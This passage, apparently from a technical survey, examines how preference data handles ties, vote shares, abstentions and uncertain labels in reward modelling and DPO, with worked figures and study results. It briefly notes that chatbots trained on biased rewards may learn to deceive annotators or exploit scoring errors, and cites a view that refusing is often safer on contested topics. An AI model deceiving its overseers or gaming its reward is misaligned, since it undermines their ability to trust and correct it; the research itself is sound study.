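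They had no large dataset in which people had reported ties, so they made their own tied pairs. For Chinese-to-English translation, a model produced 32 translations of each sentence, and the automatic metric BLEURT scored them against a reference translation. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair. The two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind, and the same method gave about 800 of each for French to English.

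For summarization, they first ran ordinary DPO on a set of human comparisons. Then, for each prompt, they treated the pair with the smallest score gap as tied. This gave about 14,000 tied pairs, or 15% of the data.

Including the tied pairs made plain DPO do worse on all three tasks. The two variants with a tie option did about as well on the full data as plain DPO did on clear pairs alone, and they stayed closer to the starting model, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

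The researchers also tested whether the trained translation models could tell clear pairs from tied ones, using 3,980 new pairs of each kind. These are the results under the Rao–Kupper rule with β = 0.1:

| Training | Clear pairs recognized | Tied pairs recognized | Standard deviation of score gap on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 13.2 |
| Plain DPO, all pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 4.8 |
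| Rao–Kupper DPO, all pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 1.3 |

Under its own rule, the Davidson variant correctly classified 79.6% of clear pairs and 67.9% of tied ones. The last column shows the effect of never training on ties. A gap of 13 means near certainty that one translation is better, although the metric scored the two almost equally.

The pull towards the starting model follows from what DPO aims for. If p is the true probability that people prefer A to B, the ideal trained model satisfies

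odds of producing A rather than B = starting odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

With p = 0.8 and β = 0.5, the odds become 16 times as high. With p = 0.5, as in a tie, they do not change. If the starting model produces A three times as often as B, it should still do so after training. Training on tied pairs therefore preserves the model's existing preferences, along with its abilities and habits, and does not teach it to give two equally good answers equally often.

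In the plain DPO runs, Chen and colleagues labelled the translation with the slightly higher score as the winner of each tied pair. The worse results are therefore evidence against treating near-ties as full wins, but not against giving each side half a win, because plain DPO with half wins has the same optimum as the Davidson variant with twice the β. A developer who labels ties as half wins may not need a new formula.

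### The case for discarding ties

Discarding ties, the simplest policy, still did well in these experiments. Plain DPO performed best when trained only on clear pairs, and the tie variants matched that performance without clearly exceeding it. This agrees with Meta's decision to leave close comparisons out of Llama 3's training. Qwen2's developers used a reward model to pick the most and least preferred of several responses, which also leaves out close pairs.

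In another setting, *RENEW* (2026) found little difference between dropping ties and training on them. It uses preferences between two predictions to train models that predict how a simple game will unfold. When both predictions had the same error, the researchers either dropped the pair or gave it a target of 0.5. On the puzzle game Sokoban, including ties reduced the error of a baseline method from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised that of the main method from 0.078 to 0.085. Most differences were within the margin of error.

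Dropping ties is therefore a reasonable choice if the only aim is to produce the best translation or summary, and it also saves computation. Keeping them makes more sense when the size of the score gap matters, or when a strong preference between equally good answers would do harm.

### How random winners shrink score gaps

A developer can drop ties only if annotators were able to report them. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, studied what happens when they were not. They assume that annotators follow the Rao–Kupper model and pick a winner at random whenever they would have reported a tie. A Bradley–Terry model trained on these choices then learns a gap that satisfies

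σ(learned gap) = P(A wins) + ½ P(tie)

With a tie parameter of 3 and a true gap of 2, the right-hand side is 0.71 + 0.12 = 0.83, so the learned gap is 1.61. At the same tie parameter, very small gaps shrink by a quarter, and no gap shrinks by more than 0.51. The reward model still always favours the better response, but less strongly than it should.

The assumption of random choice may be too pessimistic. Leanings like those of the undecided people in the kidney experiment would make the gaps shrink less.

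Liu and colleagues tested the theory on invented rewards, with simulated annotators who followed the Rao–Kupper model exactly. The Bradley–Terry model's average error in the gap was larger than that of the model with ties, by 0.021 when the tie parameter was 2 and by 0.035 when it was 10. They also used the formula to correct for the shrinkage in existing data without ties. On Anthropic's public set of human comparisons, the correction raised a very small model's accuracy from 53.3% to 60.4%. Two AI judges preferred a larger model trained with the correction to one trained by plain DPO in 54–56% of decided comparisons.

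To obtain tied pairs, the researchers asked two language models whether the responses in each of more than 160,000 comparisons were equally good. Llama 3 labeled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen2 labeled 3,553, so the number of ties depended heavily on the judge. The researchers then trained models on smaller samples with varying shares of tied pairs. As the share rose, the model trained with a tie option beat the plain DPO model more often, and its advantage was clear when every pair was tied.

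That last result probably reflects the harm of false winners more than the benefit of ties. A DPO model normally begins as a copy of the starting model, so all its score gaps are zero and a tie produces no gradient. A model trained only on ties should therefore stay unchanged, while plain DPO learns from winners that mean little.

### Ties that teach a model what to ignore

A tie has an effect once other data have pushed the two responses' scores apart. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) uses this to correct a common fault. If the better responses in a dataset are usually longer, the model may learn to reward length as well as quality, and more data of the same kind will not stop it. The paper adds pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in length.

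They analyse a model whose score is a weighted sum of features. Suppose two responses about the knee give identical advice, but one has an extra paragraph of padding. Their accuracy is the same, so accuracy contributes nothing to the gap, and training on the tie directly changes only the weight on length. If each response is equally likely to be the recorded winner, the average push is

push = (β/2) × tanh(gap/2) × difference in length

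Tanh is zero when the gap is zero and levels off at 1 for large gaps, so the most useful ties are often those on which the model currently has the strongest preference.

Moya and colleagues tested this by training a small language model to recommend hotels. A hotel's true value depended mainly on its price, location and star rating. Seven other details, such as the age of the building, were correlated with high value in the training data but with low value in the test data. With 500 ties chosen for their large score gaps, the model was right 92.1% of the time, compared with 74.6% for 500 ties chosen at random. In a second task, where the irrelevant feature was the number of emojis, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

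These pairs were equal in value because the researchers changed only details that did not affect it. Making such pairs from ordinary chatbot answers is harder because it requires edits that reliably leave quality unchanged. For example, removing a paragraph of padding may also remove a reassurance that some readers wanted.

### Testing reward models on equally good answers

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for reward models, has a Ties section of 102 prompts that each have several correct answers. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers and countless wrong ones. The researchers wrote the prompts with some help from AI models.

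The result combines two criteria. Every correct answer should score higher than every wrong one, and the margin between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. A reward model that gives red 5, green 4.5 and brown 2 meets both. One that gives red 5, green 2.5 and brown 2 meets only the first, and a chatbot trained with it would learn to say "red" more strongly than it learned to avoid "brown".

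Among the leading models of mid-2025, scores on the ties section ranged from 67.2 to 90.6 out of 100. The model with the best overall average, 84.1, scored 81.2 on ties, lower than several models that ranked below it overall. Ties scores correlated less than scores on most other sections with how well a reward model picked the best of 16 answers on other benchmarks. Malik and colleagues point out that none of those benchmarks directly tests how a model handles ties.

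Evaluations can also leave out ties for practical reasons. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) used *RewardBench 2* to test a method for judging responses but excluded the Ties section because it did not fit the set-up. The other sections have one right answer and three wrong ones for each prompt.

### Equal or merely undecided

All these methods give each response a single score and treat a tie as a sign that two scores are close. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) apply the same idea to features that an AI judge doesn't mention. They ask the judge how two texts differ, and if it doesn't mention a feature, they count this as evidence that the texts are similar in that respect. A separate term accounts for the judge's general tendency not to mention the feature, but this term is the same for every pair,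 so it cannot identify the pairs that the judge lacked the information to compare.

Philosophers use the small-improvement test to check whether two options are equal. Suppose response A recommends rest for the knee, response B recommends exercise, and an annotator finds neither better. The developer then adds a useful line to A about when to see a doctor, and the annotator agrees that the new version, A+, is better than A. If A and B were equal, A+ would also have to be better than B. If the annotator still does not prefer A+ to B, then A and B were incomparable rather than equal.

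One objection, based on Rao and Kupper's threshold, is that the improvement may be too small to notice. With a tie parameter of 3, an improvement of 0.5 over an equal rival lowers the chance of a tie only from 50% to 48%. A larger improvement makes a better test. If A+ leads A by 3, the model predicts that 87% of annotators will choose A+ over A. If A and B are equal, about 87% should also choose A+ over B. The second figure will probably be somewhat lower in practice, because A+ and A share most of their text and are easier to compare. But if most annotators still report a tie between A+ and B, a single scale with one threshold does not describe their judgements.

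An annotator who fails the test may not be torn. Someone who knows nothing about knees may also see that A+ improves on A but not know whether it beats B. A group split between rest and exercise may stay split, because the extra line gives supporters of exercise little reason to change their minds. The test can rule out equality, but separating these cases requires a "can't tell" button and records of individual votes.

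The tied translations of Chen and colleagues would almost certainly pass such a test if BLEURT scores determined the preference, since any increase in one translation's score would break the tie. Their experiments therefore tested the tie models on pairs that fit the assumption of a single scale, and the results may not apply to ties that annotators report because they are torn.

### When a conflict gets a tie label

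If annotators are torn between A and B, labelling the pair as a tie in DPO trains the model to keep the starting model's odds between the two. This is a cautious default for that pair when nobody can say which is better, but the label does damage through its effect on other pairs.

Suppose annotators prefer A+ to A 87% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 3 in the Rao–Kupper model with a tie parameter of 3. They are torn between A and B and between A+ and B, and the developer records every judgement on those two pairs as a tie. No set of scores can put A+ well above A and also put both level with B. With equal numbers of judgements on the three pairs, the model fits best when A+ leads A by only about 1.5, with B halfway between them, so the false ties halve the reward for improving A to A+. The model then predicts that 60% of annotators will choose A+ over A.

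Labeling a conflict as a tie can also distort the weights the reward model gives to features. If A is medically sounder and B is clearer, a tie implies that the extra soundness matters exactly as much as the extra clarity. This is useful information if the annotator weighed the two and found them equal. If the annotator could not weigh them, the reward model learns a trade-off that nobody endorsed and applies it to other responses.

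Adding a tie outcome to the model does not solve this. Both extensions fit a pair best with equal scores, whether ten annotators all report ties or split five against five. With their parameters fixed at 3 and 1, they predict 50% ties and 25% wins for each side in both cases, although the actual share of ties was 100% in the first and zero in the second. The four-valued preference relations record these two cases differently, so a developer can apply the tie loss only to pairs that annotators judged equal.

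## Training on shares of votes, and what a share leaves out

When annotators disagree about which of two responses is better, a developer can train on the share who chose each one instead of labeling the pair a tie. This share, a number between 0 and 1, is a soft label, whereas a hard label names one winner.

### From votes to a score gap

Suppose seven of ten annotators prefer response A and three prefer B. The share for A is 0.7, and the developer uses it as the target μ in the Bradley–Terry loss. At each training step, the pull on the score gap is proportional to

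μ − P(A beats B)

If the model gives A a probability of 0.5, the pull is 0.2 and the gap grows. If it gives A 0.9, the pull is −0.2 and the gap shrinks. At a probability of 0.7, the pull is zero and the loss is at its minimum of 0.61. This corresponds to a gap of ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. At a gap of 3, the loss is 0.95.

With a majority label, μ is 1 even after a 7–3 vote, and the pull stays positive however large the gap becomes.

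### Grades between better and worse

A single annotator can also give an intermediate answer, such as 0.5 for a tie or 0.75 for "slightly better". Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, show that such grades can go straight into the same loss if their average across annotators equals the share of people who prefer A. To help meet this condition, they suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. They compare the averaging to Francis Galton's 1907 report on 787 people who guessed the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198.

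Finer-grained labels can reduce noise without changing the average label. If 80% of people prefer A, a binary label is 1 with probability 80% and 0 otherwise. A three-level label can be 1 with probability 60% and 0.5 otherwise. Both average 0.8, but the standard deviation falls from 0.40 to 0.24.

Liu and colleagues tested this with simulated annotators on a collection of 77,016 comparisons. A reward model with 27 billion parameters supplied the "true" share for each pair, and the researchers drew the coarser labels at random from those shares. They then trained two small reward models and measured their accuracy on RewardBench, which covers different data:

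| Training labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Exact share | 81.9% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |

Most of the gain came from adding a single middle label. On new pairs from the training collection, accuracy differed by half a point or less. The simulated annotators met the averaging condition by design, whereas a person who answers "slightly better" might mean that 60% of people would prefer that response, or 90%. The finer labels also carry more information from the large reward model, which led the RewardBench ranking at the time.

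In a second experiment, they kept the number of comparisons at 32,768 and replaced some of them with ties. When a quarter, half or three-quarters of the comparisons were ties, RewardBench accuracy stayed between 75.5% and 77.5% for Llama (76.6% without ties) and between 82.4% and 84.9% for Gemma (83.2% without ties). A model trained only on ties did no better than chance, since it can fit them all by giving every response the same score.

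Many of these "ties" were mild preferences, because a pair with a true share of 0.6 received the tie label 80% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that close comparisons can replace many decisive ones with little loss, but it provides no evidence about ties that people report.

Fang and colleagues provide evidence from human votes. As baselines for their own method, they trained Bradley–Terry models on shares and on majority labels. These are the RewardBench results for the datasets with human annotators, with the cross-entropy loss as a measure of how well the predicted probabilities fit:

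| Model size and dataset | Accuracy, shares | Accuracy, majority | Loss, shares | Loss, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, MultiPref | 44.7% | 58.6% | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| 1 billion, HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 73.5% | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 1 billion, HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 64.8% | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 8 billion, MultiPref | 72.6% | 69.0% | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| 8 billion, HelpSteer2 | 87.1% | 85.1% | 0.42 | 0.44 |

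Shares gave a lower loss in four of the five cases but higher accuracy in only three. Their main benefit seems to be preventing overconfidence. A developer who only needs to know which response wins may do just as well with majority labels.

### When each item has few votes

The share among a handful of annotators is a rough estimate of the share among people in general. If m annotators are a random sample and the true share is p, the observed share has a variance of p(1 − p)/m, as *Judging with Confidence* (2025) derives. For a true share of 0.7, the standard deviation is 0.20 with five annotators, 0.14 with ten and 0.05 with a hundred.

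The number of votes needed depends on what the model has to learn. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 annotators for whether one sentence follows from the other. In matching the full distribution of answers, models trained on shares from ten votes per pair achieved 87–95% of the possible improvement over models trained on majority labels. Models needed 20 to 50 votes per pair to learn which pairs divide people. Most benchmarks collect three to five votes per item.

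Kohli also tested label smoothing, a substitute that needs no extra annotation. It moves a fixed amount of weight from the majority label to the others on every item. To measure how well a model identified divisive items, Kohli correlated the spread of its predictions with the spread of the annotators' answers. The correlation was 0.64 after training on shares from all 100 votes, 0.49 with majority labels and between 0.45 and 0.49 with smoothing. Heavy smoothing did slightly better than the shares on the most divisive third of items, but more than doubled the error on the clearest third. Training labels need to reflect how divisive each item is, and smoothing adjusts every label by the same amount.

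With few votes, it may be better not to average them at all. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trained image classifiers on photographs that many people had labelled. Instead of using the share as a fixed target, their "multipass" method uses one person's vote in each pass through the data and a different person's in the next. The expected loss is the same, because the average loss over individual votes equals the loss on their average. The results were not the same (lower is better):

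| Votes per image | Error with shares | Error with one vote at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.524 |

This may be because a network can memorize a share calculated from five votes, including its sampling error, and labels that change between passes make this harder. The improvement was somewhat larger where the few votes misrepresented the full distribution. With all the votes available, drawing one at random in each pass gave an error of 0.505 and training on shares gave 0.510, a difference well within chance. Majority labels gave an error of 0.728.

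The evidence that using individual votes works better than using shares when there are few votes is consistent but limited. Three methods that use individual votes beat shares at all four vote counts, but with five training runs per setting, no single result could remain statistically significant after correction for 12 comparisons. The experiment also used images, not comparisons between chatbot answers.

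The votes have to keep changing during training. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh drew a vote and kept it for 50 passes, the error rose from 0.503 to 0.669. This is a practical reason to store every vote and calculate the share when it is needed, since a developer cannot recover the votes from the share.

### Different votes, same share

Fang and colleagues count each tie as half a vote for each response, so ten ties and a 5–5 split have the same share, as in the knee comparison. Uneven shares can be ambiguous too. The share for A is 0.7 if seven annotators choose A and three choose B, and also if four choose A and six report a tie. A reward model trained on the shares learns the same gap from both cases, although annotators chose B only in the first. Fang and colleagues then discard every pair whose share is exactly 0.5, because their format needs one chosen and one rejected response. This removes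 both evenly split pairs and unanimous ties from the training data.

The share also leaves out the number of votes. One way to keep it is to treat the true share as unknown and update a probability distribution over its possible values. With a uniform prior, every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After a votes for A and b votes for B, the result is a Beta distribution with

mean = (a + 1) / (a + b + 2)

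standard deviation = √(mean × (1 − mean) / (a + b + 3))

Subjective logic, a formalism that the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed, expresses the same counts as three numbers that add up to 1:

belief = a / (a + b + 2)

disbelief = b / (a + b + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (a + b + 2)

| Votes for A and B | Mean | Standard deviation | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
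| 1–0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 5–5 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 50–50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

Three rows have a mean of 0.5 but describe very different situations. With no votes, the share could be anything. After a 50–50 vote, it is almost certainly between 0.4 and 0.6, so the developer can be confident that people are divided. Subjective logic represents conflict as high belief together with high disbelief, whereas the paraconsistent probabilities of Bílková and colleagues include a separate number for it.

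The number of votes matters in training too. The plain share gives a 1–0 vote and a 100–0 vote the same target of 1. The Beta mean gives them targets of 0.67 and 0.99, which correspond to score gaps of 0.7 and 4.6.

### Whether two counts are enough

Given these calculations, a Bayesian could reasonably object that four-valued labels are a crude summary of two numbers: how many annotators chose A and how many chose B. A developer who stores both counts can recognize scarce evidence from a low total and conflict from high counts on both sides. The counts also show how lopsided a vote was, which Belnap's two bits do not.

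This is right when many annotators judge each comparison, every annotator has a definite preference, and those who skip a comparison do so for reasons unrelated to the responses, such as the end of a shift. The developer should then store the counts, and can calculate any of the four values from them later.

Many datasets have only one annotator per comparison, however, so the counts are always 1–0 or 0–1 and can never show conflict. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that a single binary label makes the share hard to estimate. Their version of DPO allows for error in the observed share q by assuming that the true share could differ from it by up to

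√(ρ × q × (1 − q))

where the developer chooses ρ. Training then prepares for whichever share in that range is worst for the model, which discourages confidence on divided pairs. If ρ is 0.04, the allowance is 0.10 for a share of 0.5 and 0.06 for a share of 0.9. For a single vote, q is 0 or 1 and the allowance is zero, so the method reduces to ordinary DPO exactly where the evidence is weakest. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing 1 with a slightly lower number if the developer wants some protection, but every single-vote pair then gets the same allowance.

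A Bayesian can reply that similar comparisons also provide evidence. Even if only one annotator judges each pair, a model can learn that answer length is divisive when annotators keep disagreeing about it across thousands of pairs. But it cannot learn whether the annotator of a given pair was torn, because a torn annotator and a confident one both add 1 to a count. Saravanan and colleagues proved that more forced choices would not help.

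Ties and abstentions don't fit into two counts either. Ten ties become 5–5 if the developer counts each one as half a vote for each side, and 0–0 if the developer leaves them out.

Leaving out abstentions is harmless only if they are unrelated to the responses. Suppose twelve people see a comparison about knee surgery, two choose A and ten say they can't tell. The counts are 2–0, the same as if only two people had seen it and both had chosen A, so they don't show that most of the group couldn't judge the question.

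The Bayesian can handle all this by also counting ties, "torn" and "can't tell" answers, since a generalization of the Beta distribution covers any number of categories. But this works only if annotators were able to give those answers. The objection is therefore a good reason to store counts instead of a single summary label, but not to limit annotators to two buttons.

### Ensembles that reproduce the vote

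Even an accurate share has a limited effect when the reward model gives each response one score. If 70% of annotators prefer A, the model can learn to score A slightly higher, but a chatbot that always picks the higher-scoring response will still always pick A. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes instead training several reward models that score responses differently. Each model has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The ensemble is "pairwise calibrated" if, for every pair, the total weight of the models that score A higher equals the share of annotators who prefer A.

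Giving every annotator their own reward model would achieve this but be impractical. Halpern and colleagues prove that far fewer models are enough. For an average squared error of ε, the number needed is at most proportional to 1/ε, no matter how many annotators there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is intractable in general (NP-hard), even for a single prompt, so they add models one at a time. They train the first on the vote shares and each later one on the errors that remain, readjusting all the weights after each addition.

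They tested this on four datasets with up to eight models per ensemble. Two to four models were often enough to beat the best possible result for a single model that must pick a winner, and the gains levelled off at about six. On a pair with a share of 0.7, for example, the single model's squared error is at least 0.3² = 0.09, while two models weighted 0.7 and 0.3 can reach zero.

That limit applies only if the single model just picks a winner. A Bradley–Terry model can predict a probability of 0.7, which matches the share as well as the ensemble does. The ensemble is more useful later, when the developer trains one chatbot per reward model and can show users several answers, let them pick the chatbot that suits them, or choose a chatbot at random according to the weights.

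Calibration is also harder to measure when each pair has few votes. The observed share differs from the true one by chance, so even a perfect ensemble appears to have some error. With four annotators per pair, as in MultiPref, the squared error averages 0.0525 for pairs with a true share of 0.7.

The members of an ensemble need not correspond to real groups of people, because many mixtures of opinion produce the same shares of votes. The method also assumes that annotators and reward models always prefer one response. A developer who converts ties to half votes would therefore train half the ensemble to prefer each response, just as if the annotators had split 5–5. Picking a chatbot at random does no harm if the answers are equally good, but it is a poor way to decide between rest and exercise for an injured knee, where one answer may be wrong. Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer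 or a refusal is often safer for highly contested topics.

### Predicting the spread of opinion

Instead of several models, a single model can predict a mean and a spread for each response, as the mean-and-variance model of Zhang and colleagues does. Choices between A and B alone can't determine the spread, because they depend only on the difference between the two means divided by the noise.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, face the same difficulty with a noise level for each prompt. They show when grades of preference can resolve it, if each grade corresponds to a known margin in score. Suppose the margins are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. These add up, so three scores can account for all of them and the noise level remains undetermined. If the margin for A over C is also 1, no three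 scores can account for all the margins, and the mismatch determines the noise level. This requires several comparisons per prompt, but most prompts in their data had only one pair, so they estimate the noise from features that prompts share. They caution that the estimate may reflect model errors as well as annotators' uncertainty.

The anchors of Fang and colleagues, their labels for whether a response clears a low and a high bar, avoid the need for several comparisons. For each bar, the share of yes answers determines z, the number of standard deviations by which the response's mean exceeds the bar. Two bars give two equations for the two unknowns:

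standard deviation = (high bar − low bar) / (z for low bar − z for high bar)

mean = low bar + standard deviation × z for low bar

With bars at −1 and 1, suppose 84% of judgements put a response above the low bar and 50% put it above the high bar. The values of z are 1 and 0, so the standard deviation is 2 and the mean is 1.

Existing datasets lack such labels, so the researchers generated them with a reward model called Skywork and with two AI judges from DeepSeek. They placed the bars so that a quarter of responses fell below the low one and a quarter above the high one. These are the RewardBench results for models with 8 billion parameters:

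| Reward model | Trained on MultiPref | Trained on HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, vote shares | 72.6% | 87.1% |
| Mean and variance, no anchors | 78.3% | 88.2% |
| Anchors from Skywork | 82.9% | 88.0% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 88.8% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.1% | 87.6% |

Anchors clearly helped on MultiPref but made almost no difference on HelpSteer2. Skywork scores 93.1% on this benchmark, so the models trained with its anchors may have partly copied its judgments. Copying alone cannot explain the MultiPref result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scores only 81.7% itself.

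The researchers also got better results when they chose among several responses by favouring those with a high mean and a low predicted spread. In reinforcement learning, chatbots trained with the majority-label model or the mean-and-variance model without anchors soon got worse as they learned to exploit errors in the scores. Those trained with anchors remained stable.

The anchored model recovered the spread in simulations where the true spread was known. It is less clear what the spread measures on real data. Each anchor label came from one automated source, not a group of people, so a wide spread may reflect that source's inconsistency on similar responses rather than disagreement among annotators.

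The predicted spread is also no substitute for the number of votes. The model should predict the same wide spread whether 10 votes split 5–5 or 100 votes split 50–50, although the evidence for that spread is much stronger with 100 votes. The model also predicts a spread for responses unlike any that annotators have judged, and its two numbers don't indicate that this prediction is a guess.

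## Items that nobody could judge

Suppose a user asks whether a new drug is safe to take with their blood-pressure tablets. One response rules out any interaction, while the other calls one unlikely and advises asking a pharmacist. An annotator with no medical training can't check either response. The developer can make the annotator pick one anyway, delete the comparison, or store "I cannot tell" as a separate label.

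### Guess, delete or store

In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 comparisons, each comparison is between a confident answer and a hesitant one, and each kind of answer is right half the time. Annotators can check 600 comparisons and choose the right answer in all of them, so the confident answer wins 300. They can't check the other 400.

If the developer forces a guess and annotators favour the confident answer 70% of the time, the reward model receives 280 labels for confidence and 120 against it. Over the whole dataset, 580 labels favour confidence and 420 don't, which produces a score gap of 0.32. The result is worse if the reward model can recognise the uncheckable topics, because it will then learn a gap of 0.85 on those 400 items and none on the other 600, rewarding confidence only where nobody could catch a mistake. A chatbot trained on such scores may even learn to deceive annotators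 who can't see everything.

More annotators would not help, because a majority vote amplifies any bias they share. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists a preference for fluent wrong answers as a common error in preference data, and recommends fact-checking, expert labels and retrieving sources. Training can also amplify a bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that superficial features were unevenly distributed between chosen and rejected responses in a dataset used to train four reward models. The models often relied on these features more than people did.

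Deleting the 400 guesses leaves the reward model to extrapolate from the 600 checkable comparisons. That works well here, because the model learns no preference for confident answers from those 600 and should have none on the deleted items. But if confident answers had been right in 60% of the checkable comparisons, the model would have learned a reward gap of 0.41 in their favor and applied it to drug questions, where confidence may be unrelated to correctness.

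At first, the reward model learns no more from a stored abstention than from a deleted comparison. But storing the abstentions leaves the developer with a list of 400 comparisons to send to a pharmacist or a search tool.

### Uncertain findings in chest X-rays

Researchers in medical imaging have tried all three treatments on real data. *CheXpert* (2019) is a collection of more than 200,000 chest X-rays. Software read the radiologists' reports and marked each of 14 findings as positive, negative or uncertain. *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images* (2025) lists five ways to train on the uncertain labels:

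- Ignore them
- Count them all as negative
- Count them all as positive
- Train a model on the definite labels and let it fill in the uncertain ones
- Treat "uncertain" as a third class

The first method deletes uncertain findings and the last stores them as uncertain. The second and third each give every uncertain finding the same label, and the choice of label affects accuracy. *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models* (2021) checked the software's labels for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, using the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for perfect labels. The score was 0.30 when uncertain findings were counted as negative and 0.51 when they were counted as positive. Radiologists probably don't mention a possible collapse unless something on the image suggests it, so their uncertainty is itself weak evidence of one.

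The choice can also change what a "positive" case is. In the test data of *Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design* (2026), 45 studies are labelled positive for fluid in the lungs if uncertain findings count as positive, and 20 if they count as negative. More than half of the 45 are therefore uncertain cases.

Deleting the uncertain labels avoids this but can discard a lot of data. In *CheXpert*, 12.78% of the labels for consolidation (fluid or other material filling the air spaces of the lung) are uncertain, and only 6.78% are positive.

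*A two-step explainable approach for COVID-19 computer-aided diagnosis from chest x-ray images* (2021) kept the uncertain findings with a target of 0.5. Compared with ignoring them, this raised AUROC by 0.01 to 0.03 for four of the five findings and lowered it by 0.01 for the fifth. The researchers also rebalanced positive and negative cases, so the gain may not come from the uncertain labels. A target of 0.5 also makes an abstention look like a tie.

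### When deletion biases the data

*Classification of Chest XRay Diseases through image processing and analysis techniques* (2026) compares ignoring uncertain labels to listwise deletion, which discards every record with a missing value, and warns that ignoring them could bias the model. Whether bias occurs depends on why the values are missing.

Skips unrelated to the responses only make the dataset smaller. If annotators skip every drug question and judge every cooking question, the cooking labels are still correct. The reward model gets no labels for drug questions, but the developer can find that gap by looking at the topics.

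The dangerous case is one in which abstention depends on which answer is right. Annotators may find it easier to confirm a confident answer that is right than to refute one that is wrong. The 1,000 comparisons might then divide like this:

| | Confident answer right | Confident answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators judge correctly | 400 | 200 |
| Annotators abstain | 100 | 300 |

After deletion, the confident answer wins 400 of the remaining 600 comparisons, or 67%, although it is right in only half of the original 1,000. Every remaining label is correct, but the dataset is almost as biased as it would be with forced guesses on the other 400. If those guesses again favoured the confident answer 280 to 120, it would win 68% of all 1,000 comparisons.

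*Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) corrects a related bias. People can compare only the items they come across, so widely available items appear in too many comparisons. The paper weights each comparison by 1 divided by its probability of being observed. In the table, annotators judged 80% of the comparisons in the first column and 40% in the second, so the weights are 1.25 and 2.5, and both weighted totals are 500.

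For items in a shop, a researcher can estimate these probabilities from how often each item is available. For abstentions, the probabilities depend on which answer is right, which the annotators couldn't tell, so the developer needs a small amount of outside information. An expert who checks a random 40 of the 400 abstentions will find the confident answer wrong in about 30. Scaling this result up to all 400 gives an estimate for the full 1,000 comparisons that is typically off by about three percentage points. The developer can draw this sample only if they have kept the abstentions.

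*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang et al.) dropped 10% of the tasks because their annotations differed too much. These deletions also bias the data if annotators disagree more when a certain kind of response is better.

### Paying annotators to admit that they are not sure

Stored abstentions are useful only if annotators abstain honestly. Someone who earns money for each correct answer should always guess, since abstaining earns nothing. Someone paid the same for every response is tempted to press "not sure" without reading the item. Krosnick and colleagues suspected survey respondents of choosing "no opinion" for a similar reason.

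In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) designed a payment that discourages both guessing and skipping questions the worker could probably answer. The developer hides a few questions with known answers among the rest and scores only those. A correct answer scores 1/T, "I'm not sure" scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, where T is the confidence above which the developer wants an answer. The payment is proportional to the product of the scores. With T = ½, three hidden questions and a maximum of 80 cents, the reward starts at 10 cents, doubles with each correct answer and drops to zero after any mistake.

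If an annotator is right with probability p, answering multiplies the expected payment by p/T, while abstaining leaves it unchanged. Answering therefore raises the expected payment only if p is greater than T. With two options, T has to be above ½, because everyone is at least 50% confident in one of them. With T = 0.75, the reward starts at 34 cents and grows by a third with each correct answer. An annotator who is 60% sure should abstain, because answering would multiply the expected payment by 0.8. At 90%, the multiplier is 1.2, so the annotator should answer.

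A simpler scheme adds up the rewards, paying a full share for each correct answer, a fraction T of a share for each abstention and nothing for a mistake. It also makes honesty the best policy, but it is far more generous to people who do no work. These are the average payments with T = ½, three hidden questions and two options for each:

| Annotator's behaviour | Adding | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|
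| Three correct answers | 80 cents | 80 cents |
| Guesses every time | 40 cents | 10 cents |
| Abstains every time | 40 cents | 10 cents |
| Two correct answers and one mistake | 53 cents | 0 cents |

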